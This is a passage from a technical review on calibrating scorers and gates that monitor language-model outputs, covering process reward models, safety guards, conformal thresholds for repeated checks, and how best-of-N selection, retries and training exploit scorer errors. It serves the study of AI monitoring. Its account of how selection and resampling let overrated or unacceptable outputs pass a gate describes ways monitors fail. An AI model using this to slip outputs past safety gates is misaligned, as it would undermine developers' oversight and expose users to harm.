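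Platt scaling with a positive a and temperature scaling keep the order of the scores, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. None of these three methods can separate two outputs that have the same score but different chances of success. For example, in an experiment by Raghu and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B reported its confidence while working on 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, and nearly always gave a value of about 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Its log score was 5.66 nats (units of the natural logarithm) worse than that of a constant forecast at the average success rate. Platt scaling eliminated this gap, but the corrected forecasts beat the constant one by only 0.008 nats, and the AUC barely changed.

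These corrections may also matter little to a gate whose developer sets the threshold from observed outcomes, because if the scores are too high, the threshold ends up higher too. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tests gates that decide which inputs a simpler model can handle. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and a relative of Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.18 to 0.06, but the share of inputs that the gate sent to the simpler model changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. How well the scores ranked the inputs had a much larger effect.

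### Corrections that use the prefix

A repair can distinguish prefixes with equal scores if it has access to more than the score. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, retrain a small part of a process reward model to predict the success rates that they measured with rollouts. Their method, *quantile regression*, predicts several points of the distribution of possible success rates. For a chosen level β, the loss for a prediction r and a measured success rate p is

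β × (p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − p) if r is too high

With β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. It is lowest when about 10% of the measured rates fall below the prediction, so the prediction is a cautious estimate. With β = 0.5, the best prediction is the median. Park and colleagues train the model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles together.

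The extra outputs serve the same purpose as κ in BetaPRM, which distinguishes a prefix known to succeed half the time from one whose success rate is uncertain. But they also reflect noise in the labels. Suppose every prefix of some kind has a true success rate of 0.5. With eight rollouts each, the 10% level of the measured rates is 0.25, so the model would learn to report uncertainty that comes only from having too few rollouts. This would make a gate that uses the 10% level more cautious, but it would also increase false blocks.

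Quantile regression has two further weaknesses. The developer must choose the levels before training, and the model learns each level separately, so its 60% level can come out below its 50% level. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) tries to remove both weaknesses with *conditional optimal transport*. Optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement. For single numbers, that means matching the lowest value with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on. This matching gives the whole curve of levels at once.

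"Conditional" means that the curve depends on the process reward model's hidden state for the prefix. The method represents the curve as the slope of a function that the network's design forces to be convex. The slope of a convex function never falls, so the levels can't cross. The developer can choose any level after training. The method trains on the same kind of rollouts, plus the scores and hidden states. It can't add information that the hidden states lack, and Ma and colleagues warn that it does badly when the original scores rank prefixes badly or the problems change.

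### How much process reward models overestimate

Park and colleagues measured the success rates for 500 training problems from the MATH dataset. A generator produced eight solutions to each problem, then eight continuations from every prefix of each solution. The measured success rate was the share of a prefix's continuations that reached the right answer. They note that a typical solution has 20 or more steps, which makes at least 640,000 continuations per generator. They repeated this for six generators because a prefix's value depends on the model that completes it.

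They tested the scorers on MATH500, a set of 500 similar problems, and on 60 harder AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Qwen-PRM, from the Qwen team discussed above, and Shepherd-PRM, the Math-Shepherd scorer, both overestimated success. The error was larger for weaker generators and harder problems. For many prefixes it was close to 1, meaning that the scorers gave near-certain odds of success to solutions that almost always failed. Such errors are expected because the scorers learned from hard labels and receive no information about which generator will continue the solution.

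The table gives the ECE of Qwen-PRM before and after quantile regression, using the median as the repaired score:

| Generator | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
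| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The repair helped in every row, and most on the AIME problems, even though its training data contained none. Some of these results are easier to achieve than they look. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so a scorer that always predicted zero would probably also have an ECE of about 0.004. On MATH500, the error that weights all groups equally rose for two generators, from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. The repair must have made some of the less common scores less well calibrated, and a gate's threshold could lie among them.

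Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate of its group) often worked for weak generators on MATH500, where nearly all scores were too high. They generally failed on AIME. If a score of 0.9 means an 80% chance of success on one set of problems and 20% on another, no formula that uses only the score can be right for both.

Park and colleagues then used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for at least one success with probability C is

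N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. They calculated N from the prompt alone, with a maximum of 64. Qwen-PRM's original scores gave an average of 1.04 attempts on MATH500 for every generator. One attempt is enough only if p is at least 0.99, so the scorer must have rated at least 96% of the problems that high before the generator had written anything. On AIME, it rated at least three quarters of them that high. A gate that used these scores to reject prompts the generator was unlikely to solve would have let almost everything through, even for a generator that solved one AIME problem in 240.

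The repaired scores reduced sampling much more on MATH500 than on AIME. At the cautious 10% level, the system used 23% to 64% of the 64 samples on MATH500, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower than when it always took all 64. On AIME, it used 91% to 100% of the samples.

### When the same repairs fail

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with three process reward models and their own versions of the repairs. The changes in ECE, averaged over the same six generators, were:

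| Scorer | Problems | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM | MATH500 | −70% | −47% |
| Qwen-PRM | AIME | −52% | −25% |
| ReasonEval | MATH500 | −26% | −23% |
| ReasonEval | AIME | −33% | −20% |
| Shepherd-PRM | MATH500 | −9% | +1% |
| Shepherd-PRM | AIME | +48% | +56% |

Optimal transport did better on average than quantile regression in every row, but two limitations make the comparison less decisive. Ma and colleagues fit quantile regression as a single layer on fixed hidden states, whereas Park and colleagues also retrain parts of the scorer. The MATH500 results also include problems that Ma and colleagues used to train the repairs.

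In the last row, both repairs made calibration worse. Shepherd-PRM's ECE on AIME answers from R1-Qwen-7B rose from 0.22 to 0.55 with optimal transport and to 0.44 with quantile regression. Both repairs were fitted to problems easier than these, where reliable scores matter most to a gate. Even the successful repairs left large errors. For the same generator, optimal transport reduced Qwen-PRM's ECE on AIME from 0.77 to 0.42, still far too high for a threshold stated as a probability. A developer should therefore compare the repaired scores with the original ones on the problems the gate will handle.

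### Moving a calibrated judge to other prompts

Simple corrections have the same weakness. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model. The first, a "decision model", has an extra output layer trained to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities. The second is an ordinary prompted judge, whose probability comes from the next-token probabilities of the answer options. They ran each judge on both orders of the options and averaged the results, because the order affects the answer. Without averaging, the ordinary judge's accuracy on one benchmark fell by 5.4 percentage points.

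They fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers only and then applied it to other kinds of prompt. The table gives the ECE before and after:

| Prompts | Decision model | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
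| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

In every case, the correction helped the decision model and hurt the ordinary judge, so a developer who prompts a judge shouldn't assume that its calibration on one task will carry over to another.

Code was the hardest case for the decision model. Among code answers that it originally scored above 0.9, only 74% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model can't find some bugs just by reading the code. Refitting Platt scaling on 100 code labels lowered the ECE to 0.090, but Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores, so it can't identify the 26% of high-scoring answers that were wrong. Once the scores are calibrated, a gate that requires a 90% chance of success might have to withhold nearly all of these high-scoring answers.

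A change in difficulty can be enough to turn underestimates into overestimates. When the decision model judged a small model's answers to ordinary MATH training problems, its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge, and its scores were 0.04 to 0.06 too low on average. On the problems that the small model mostly failed, the same correction led to the overestimate described earlier, with an average score of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. This is partly because the correction was fitted to a more even mix of right and wrong answers and doesn't allow for the higher share of wrong ones.

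### Safety guards

A safety guard is a scorer that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Many are language models that write their verdict as text. As *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out, such guards don't directly output a probability for each class, so developers usually derive one from the probabilities of the verdict tokens.

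In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and estimates how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, the difference between the two log-probabilities gives the log-odds that the text is unsafe. On held-out safety benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking texts by how unsafe they were.

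Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts to the guards a tenth at a time. When a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, Qwen3Guard and most other guards often jumped from a low risk estimate to near certainty that the prompt was harmful, even if the full prompt was harmless. LLaDA-Guard's risk estimates changed more gradually. Such jumps are a problem for a gate that checks partial text, because it acts before the rest of the sentence shows that the phrase is harmless.

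A guard that is well calibrated on complete replies can still interrupt many harmless ones when it checks them sentence by sentence. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, a guard for replies to text and images, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. But when ResponseGuard checked replies after every sentence, with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones. Temperature scaling can't reduce that number because it leaves every score on the same side of 0.5.

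ResponseGuard's scores are still useful for deciding which cases to pass on. When Na removed the half of the cases with the least certain scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A competing guard, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, gives the developer far less choice because 99.8% of its scores were 0 or 1. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it caught about a tenth of the harmful ones it had caught before. Recalibration can't help here either, because it gives cases with the same score the same new score.

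*UniGuard*, one of two October 2026 studies that tested guards' calibration on unfamiliar inputs, adds a calibration term to the guard's training loss. The guard decides a case only if its confidence exceeds a threshold tuned on development data, and otherwise passes it to a person or a stronger model. Without the calibration term, the guard did very well on the cases it kept, but it kept only the easy ones and passed on most of the rest when the input format changed. With the term, the original threshold remained useful.

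*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets the second model hadn't seen, the best combination of models had an ECE of 0.206, but the estimates were still good at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. A developer could use them to send the most doubtful tenth of verdicts to a reviewer, but a rule such as "review anything below 80%" would need labels from the new data.

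## Setting the threshold when an output is checked many times

A gate that checks after every token may compare a score with its threshold hundreds of times, so a threshold that works well for a single check can block too many good outputs. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how the scores change during generation.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the developer, a wrong answer does damage D, and handing the task to a fallback is worth F. An output with value V is worth V − (1 − V)D on average if it runs to the end, so the gate should stop it when

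V < (F + D)/(1 + D)

If wrong answers do no harm and the fallback is worth 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With the same fallback, the threshold rises to 0.875 if a wrong answer does as much harm as three right answers do good. The developer can also add a penalty for the remaining computation to the numerator.

The earlier rule from Davidov and colleagues, which stops an output when V falls below F, covers the case where D is zero and computation is free. V is the value of finishing without any gate, however, and a gate can check again later. That makes waiting worth something. Take a harder version of the earlier word problem, in which the generator sets up the equation only 40% of the time, and trying numbers works only 15% of the time. The value of the prompt is

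0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45

With a fallback worth 0.5, the rule stops at once and earns 0.5. A gate that waited for the choice of method would let the equation run and hand over the rest, earning

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66

Davidov and colleagues prove that, compared with a gate that checks only once, at a later position, their rule loses at most the average amount by which outputs it has already stopped would have recovered above F by that position. Here that limit is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the whole difference. The loss is zero if outputs never recover after falling below F. It's also zero compared with a gate that sees only the prompt, because no rule can stop earlier than that.

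They also prove that the rule is optimal if the generator always gives the best answer it can. But waiting has no value for such a generator, since its chance of success never changes while it produces the output. For a real generator, a lower threshold early in the output may earn more.

A second result limits how much a gate can gain. If a single token never changes the value by more than d, the average gain over running every output to the end is at most

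a₁F + (a − a₁)d

where a is the share of outputs that the gate stops and a₁ is the share it stops at the prompt. If the gate stops 40% of outputs, all partway through, and d is 0.05, the gain is at most 0.02 per output. When the value first slips below F, continuing is still worth almost as much as stopping. The larger gains come from hopeless prompts and sudden mistakes. When an output goes wrong gradually, most of the benefit is the computation saved, which this formula doesn't count.

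### Stopping a fixed share of outputs

In their main experiments, Davidov and colleagues chose what share of outputs to stop. Setting a threshold for that share requires knowing the lowest score each held-out output reaches across its checks. If 10% of these lowest scores are below 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 stops 10% of outputs. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't need to be calibrated.

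Checking at every token also outperformed a single check with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger generator than Phi-3 that solves 43% of the OlympiadBench problems. When each gate withheld 90% of the model's answers, 91% of the rest were correct with checks at every token, compared with 75% for the best gate that checked once at token 100 and 69% for the best prompt-only gate. Checking at every token saves less computation than a prompt-only gate because the model generates part of an answer before the gate stops it. It saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a prompt-only gate when the gates withheld 10% of the answers, and 92% to 95% as many when they withheld 90%.

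The probe's scores need to be calibrated if the developer states the threshold as the value of the fallback, so Davidov and colleagues corrected them with isotonic regression before calculating the average payoff.

A developer who knows the costs can avoid this problem by testing thresholds on complete, graded outputs. For each candidate threshold, the developer applies the gate to these outputs, counts F as the payoff for each one the gate would have stopped, and adds up the payoffs. The threshold with the highest total is the best one for that scorer and checking schedule, whether or not the scores are probabilities.

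Setting the threshold to stop a fixed share of outputs doesn't limit the gate's errors. If a gate stops 10% of outputs when only 5% are wrong, at least half of the outputs it stops are correct. The share stopped can also change with the prompts. Davidov and colleagues found that the share stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average, but they set and tested the threshold on random halves of the same test set.

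### How false blocks add up

Suppose each check has a 1% chance of blocking a good output. With 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one block is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

Successive prefixes share most of their text, so their scores usually move together and the real figure is lower. It can still be high. The guard described earlier interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies when it checked every sentence.

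The simplest protection is to divide the permitted rate of false blocks by the number of checks. To keep false blocks below 5% over 50 checks, each check may block at most 0.1% of good outputs. This works however the scores are related, but it's usually much too strict. For a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens checked at every token, the limit per check would be 0.001%, which is too low to measure with a few hundred graded outputs.

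### A limit that holds for any number of checks

If the scores V are exact values, the number of checks doesn't matter when setting the threshold. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues prove this in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) by tracking the odds of failure, (1 − V)/V, among outputs that end well.

Suppose the current value is V, and the generator chooses continuation z with probability π(z), after which the value is V_z. Continuations that often succeed are overrepresented among good outputs. By Bayes' rule, z appears there with probability π(z)V_z/V. The average odds of failure after the next step are therefore

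Σ_z [π(z)V_z/V] × [(1 − V_z)/V_z] = Σ_z π(z)(1 − V_z)/V = (1 − V)/V

V_z cancels, and the last step holds because the average of V_z is V. So the odds of failure form a martingale among good outputs. In the original word problem, these odds are 0.34/0.66 = 0.515 before a method is chosen. Of the correct answers, 82% use the equation, where the odds are 0.11, and 18% try numbers, where the odds are 2.33, so the average is still 0.515.

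Under *Ville's inequality* (1939), a martingale that is never negative reaches m times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/m. For example, a gambler starts with £1, plays only fair games, never goes into debt and stops on reaching £20. The gambler's average wealth stays at £1, so the probability of reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays.

The value is below c when the odds of failure are above (1 − c)/c. If p is the value at the prompt, the odds start at (1 − p)/p, so

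P(V ever falls below c, given that the output ends well) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.2, this is 0.25 × 0.053 = 1.3%, whether the gate checks ten times or ten thousand. The limit is much weaker for generators that fail more often:

| Chance of success at the prompt | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.66 | 5.7% | 13% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 11% | 25% | 100% |

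For a mix of prompts, the same formula gives the average limit over all good outputs, with p as the overall share of good outputs. The limit can be higher for individual prompts. If 95% of all outputs are good, a gate with c = 0.2 blocks at most 1.3% of good outputs overall, but for a prompt where only half the outputs are good, it could block up to 25% of the good ones.

The formula gives an upper limit on the share of good outputs that are blocked, and the real share can be much lower. In the word problem, a threshold of 0.5 blocks 18% of good outputs, while the limit is 52%. The two differ partly because the value jumps well past the threshold instead of just reaching it.

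### Why learned scores need graded outputs

The proof fails for a learned scorer because its errors can lower the score when the true value hasn't changed. Suppose an output's true value stays near 0.95, but the scorer mistakenly scores one prefix in 1,000 below 0.2. If these errors are independent, a good 500-token output has a 39% chance of being wrongly blocked instead of 1.3%.

Calibrated scores don't guarantee a low rate of false blocks, even with a single check. In an example by Sadhuka and colleagues, 99,000 of 100,000 outputs score 0.005 and the other 1,000 score 0.5. Each score matches the fraction of good outputs in its group, so the groups contain 495 and 500 good outputs. A developer who wants at most 1% false blocks might block everything that scores below 0.01, but this gate would block 495 of the 995 good outputs, or about 50%.

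*Conformal risk control* sets the threshold from observed outcomes instead. Einbinder and colleagues let the generator answer 1,000 held-out prompts without a gate, kept only the replies graded safe, and recorded each one's lowest score. On HH-RLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, about 860 of the 1,000 replies were safe. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 43rd-lowest of those 860 scores.

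If a new safe reply is one more draw from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks. The chance that it falls below the threshold is then 43/861, or just under 5%. In general, with n good outputs and a limit of α, the threshold is the minimum at rank α(n + 1), rounded down.

This argument doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or even useful. It covers repeated checks because each output's minimum score is taken over all its checks. If the scorer is poor, the threshold must be very low to keep the false-block rate down, so the gate catches few bad outputs.

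### A 5% limit in practice

Einbinder and colleagues used the threshold to steer replies instead of stopping them. Their method, value-filtered decoding, draws a token from the generator and scores the text with that token added. If the score is below c, it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one. A false block here is any change to a reply that would have been safe anyway.

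The scorer, a probe on the generator's hidden states, ranked replies well (AUC about 0.95), but its ECE was between 0.13 and 0.20. Its training loss gave unsafe replies more than twice the weight of safe ones, which tends to push the scores below the true probabilities. A threshold from Ville's inequality would therefore have been unreliable. With the conformal threshold, the observed false-block rate closely followed the chosen limit.

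On HH-RLHF, 84% of the replies were harmless without steering. The results with steering were:

| Limit on false blocks | Replies unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 25% | 64% | 90% | 48% |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 45% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 43% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% |

With a 5% limit on false blocks, steering had no measurable benefit, but the scorer probably wasn't the main problem. The method changed 17% of the replies, and at most about 4% of all replies were safe ones it changed. The other 13% or so would have been unsafe, which is most of the unsafe replies, but the method seems to have often replaced them with other unsafe text. A limit this strict forces a low threshold, and a new token only has to clear that threshold. A gate that withheld the same replies might have prevented much more harm.

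A limit of 45% raised the share of harmless replies to 94% but changed more than half of the replies. The decline in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful. Three other steering methods changed every reply. At a similar level of safety, value-filtered decoding stayed closer to the original text than any of them.

Einbinder and colleagues also tested value-filtered decoding with random noise added to the scores at every token. Noise affects its threshold rule only if it moves a score across the threshold. Controlled decoding, the method they compared it with, uses the size of every score to reweight the possible tokens. Across five noise levels and three datasets, value-filtered decoding gave a larger share of harmless replies in 14 of 15 comparisons. With the heaviest noise on HH-RLHF, 94.5% of its replies were harmless, compared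 with 89% for controlled decoding.

This test measured only harmlessness and used lenient limits of 45% to 85%. Noise at every token should cause errors mainly by pushing the scores of safe replies below the threshold, so a developer would still need to measure false blocks. Davidov and colleagues measured how noise affects the errors of a gate that stops outputs. When the noise was as large as the normal variation between outputs' lowest scores, accuracy on the released GSM8K answers fell by only 1% to 2%. It fell by 7% to 9% when the noise was twice as large, and results on OlympiadBench were more sensitive to noise.

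### Using the whole history of scores

A threshold on the lowest score treats a brief dip the same as a long run of low scores. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, uses all the scores so far. It estimates the *density ratio*

M_t = P(scores up to step t | the run fails) / P(scores up to step t | the run succeeds)

A ratio of 6 means that this sequence of scores is six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. To estimate it, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression for each step, which predicts the probability of success, g, from the scores so far. If s is the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

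M_t = [(1 − g)/g] × [s/(1 − s)]

For example, if 60% of runs succeed and g is 0.2, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

An exact density ratio is a martingale among successful runs and starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, a gate that stops a run when the ratio reaches 20 would block at most 5% of successes. No other statistic with this guarantee from Ville's inequality has a logarithm that grows faster on average in failed runs, so the ratio should also detect failures early. The estimated ratio isn't exact, so E-valuator sets the threshold from data. It trains the regressions on half of the labelled runs. It then records the highest ratio reached in each successful run in the other half and places the threshold near the top of these maxima.

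Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. After each tool call by an agent, Claude Haiku 3.5 stated the probability that the agent would succeed. These scores were weak, with an AUC of 0.65. With a limit of 40% on false blocks, the results were:

| Gate | Successes blocked | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the stated probability is below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
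| Density ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Stated probability, threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |

Using the stated probability directly exceeded the limit by a wide margin. The estimated density ratio with a theoretical threshold exceeded it only slightly, and E-valuator stayed below it while catching nearly as many failures. The last gate also stayed below the limit, at less than a third of the allowed rate, probably because Haiku repeats a few round numbers. Many runs therefore have the same lowest score, and the threshold has to block all of them or none. Part of E-valuator's advantage over this gate may come from its finer-grained scores. Comparing the two at equal false-block rates would settle this.

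E-valuator's savings were sometimes small. On MATH problems, it used 84% of the tokens and solved 49%, compared with 57% without a gate. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have saved about as many tokens and left an accuracy of 48%. The gates based on the raw scores used more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy. E-valuator's best result on any dataset was keeping 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

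### How many successes the threshold needs

Conformal risk control limits the average false-block rate over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 good outputs and a 5% limit, it sets the threshold at the lowest of their 19 minimum scores. The average rate is then exactly 5%, but there is a 38% chance that the threshold from any one calibration set blocks more than 5% of good outputs.

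E-valuator instead limits the chance, δ, of getting a threshold that blocks more than a share α of successes. The strictest useful threshold for n successes is the highest of their maxima. It's too low only if all n runs happened to stay below the level that a share α of successes exceed. The probability of that is (1 − α)^n, so the developer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With fewer successes, E-valuator never stops anything. The required numbers are:

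| Permitted false blocks (α) | Chance of exceeding it (δ) | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

These numbers count only successful runs in the half of the data used to set the threshold. If the agent succeeds 16% of the time, getting 59 successes takes about 370 runs, and training the regressions takes about another 370.

Using the minimum of 59 successes also makes the gate very cautious, because the threshold blocks only 1.7% of good runs on average when the limit is 5%. With 300 successes, the threshold can be set just below the eight highest maxima, and the average rises to 3%. More calibration data therefore lets the gate catch more failures under the same limit. On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results, while with 100 the results varied more between random splits.

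### What the limits assume

Both methods assume that the good outputs in use come from the same source as those used to set the threshold, with prompts from the same source and the same generator, scorer and checking schedule. A developer who calibrates with a check every ten steps and then checks at every step will block more good outputs, because the extra checks can lower an output's minimum score but never raise it. Liang and colleagues set their threshold on 90 successful runs, more than the 59 required, and it still failed on SWE-bench Pro.

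The limit also applies to good outputs as a whole. If one good answer in five comes from a hard prompt, a gate can block 1% of the good answers to easy prompts and 21% of those to hard ones and still meet a 5% limit. To make the limit hold for each kind of prompt, a developer has to set a separate threshold for each and needs enough good outputs of each kind to do so.

Whether a reply counts as "good" depends on the grader. Einbinder and colleagues used a small language model to label replies as safe or unsafe, and on a balanced sample its labels matched their own in 256 of 280 cases. Their limit therefore applies to replies that this model labels safe.

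### Limiting false releases

A limit on false blocks doesn't restrict how many bad outputs the gate releases, because a gate that never blocks anything has no false blocks. With a 40% limit on false blocks, E-valuator still missed 22% of the failures on HotpotQA.

Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the roles of success and failure gives a limit on misses. The developer then collects unacceptable outputs and sets the threshold high enough to catch nearly all of them. The sample sizes are the same, so a 5% limit, with a 5% chance of exceeding it, requires 59 unacceptable outputs. If one output in 1,000 is unacceptable, the developer has to grade about 59,000 outputs to find that many. A 1% limit requires grading about 299,000.

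Testers can write harmful examples or provoke the generator into producing them, which is much quicker than collecting them from normal use. But the limit then applies to outputs like those examples, and harmful outputs in normal use may be harder to detect.

A developer may want at most 5% false blocks and at most 5% misses. If the limit on false blocks requires a threshold of 0.2 or lower and the limit on misses requires 0.4 or higher, no single threshold meets both limits. The gate can stop outputs that fall below 0.2, release those that stay above 0.4, and send the rest to a stronger scorer or a person. If too many outputs fall in between, the developer needs a better scorer.

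Another option is to limit the share of all prompts for which a bad output reaches the user. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual errors. Its system gives each claim in an answer a confidence score, multiplies the scores, and releases only answers whose product reaches a threshold. The system can also abstain, which counts as error-free. The paper sets the threshold using several graded answers to each calibration prompt.

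Limiting the error rate among the remaining answers is harder than limiting false blocks. The number of false blocks never falls as the threshold rises, so it reaches its limit at a clear point. The error rate can go up or down, because a higher threshold may remove a right answer and leave a wrong one. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the error rate with an upper estimate that only falls as the threshold rises. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, errors stayed close to the chosen limit, and the answers were more useful than those from an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims.

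Because abstentions count as error-free, the answers that users receive can have a higher error rate than the limit. If a system abstains on half of all prompts and answers 5% of all prompts incorrectly, 10% of its answers are wrong. The limit also offers little protection against rare harm. If one output in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that releases everything meets a 1% limit on dangerous outputs. To show that a gate catches most dangerous outputs, the developer still has to find enough of them to test it.

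## What happens when outputs are selected or trained to pass

A threshold set on graded outputs is reliable only if later outputs are produced and selected in the same way. Many systems instead sample 100 answers and release the highest-scoring one, retry until an answer passes, or train the generator to get high scores. These methods favour outputs that the scorer overrates, so a scorer that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the outputs that pass.

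### The optimizer's curse

The highest of several noisy predictions tends to be an overestimate, as with Q-learning's labels, because a prediction is more likely to be the highest if its error is upward. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this is a general problem for anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value, even if each estimate is right on average.

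The curse makes the estimate too high, but the choice can still be good. Suppose a generator writes 100 candidates whose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer's noise is also standard normal. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true quality behind a score s, which for averages of zero is

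E[quality | s] = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) = s/2

The winner's quality therefore averages 1.8, far better than a random candidate's, but a developer who reads the score as the true quality expects 3.5.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates with Bayes' rule before using them, which here means halving every score. The halved scores are calibrated, so outputs with a halved score of 1.8 have an average quality of 1.8, even if each was selected because it had the highest score of 100.

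Developers usually check calibration on ordinary outputs, but the highest-scoring of 100 candidates typically comes from the top 1% of scores. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of the highest-scoring one approaches the share of correct outputs at the top of the score range. A developer who plans to select the highest-scoring of many outputs should therefore grade extra outputs from the top of the range, just as a gate's developer should grade extra outputs near the threshold.

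### Rare large errors

When scoring errors are normally distributed, adding candidates always raises the winner's average quality, though slowly. Rare large errors can make additional candidates lower it. Suppose a scorer measures quality exactly, except that it adds 10 points to one output in 1,000, regardless of quality. With 100 candidates, the pool contains an overrated output 10% of the time, and the winner's quality averages 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, the pool contains one 63% of the time, and the winner's average quality falls to 1.4, even though its score rises.

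An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large errors become rare only slowly as their size grows. An extreme score is then much more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality. A common safeguard in training is a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the generator's outputs have moved from those of the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed error, a generator can get arbitrarily high scores under this penalty without being any more useful than the original. With light-tailed error, loosening the penalty makes the generator as useful as one likes. The reward models tested in the paper appeared to have light-tailed error.

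For right and wrong answers, the outcome depends on which group has more very high scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where each group's scores are normal. If right answers have the higher mean μ but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation σ, accuracy first rises with the number of candidates and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

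n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5 instead, n* is only about 7. An ordinary reward-model benchmark can't detect this difference because it tests pairs of answers, which measures only whether choosing between two candidates helps.

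Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy improved steadily with more candidate answers in some settings and declined in others.

### Retrying until an output passes

A gate that resamples gives the generator another chance after each block. Suppose every output the generator can produce for a prompt is unacceptable, and the gate misses 1% of such outputs independently. The probability of releasing one within 100 tries is

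1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

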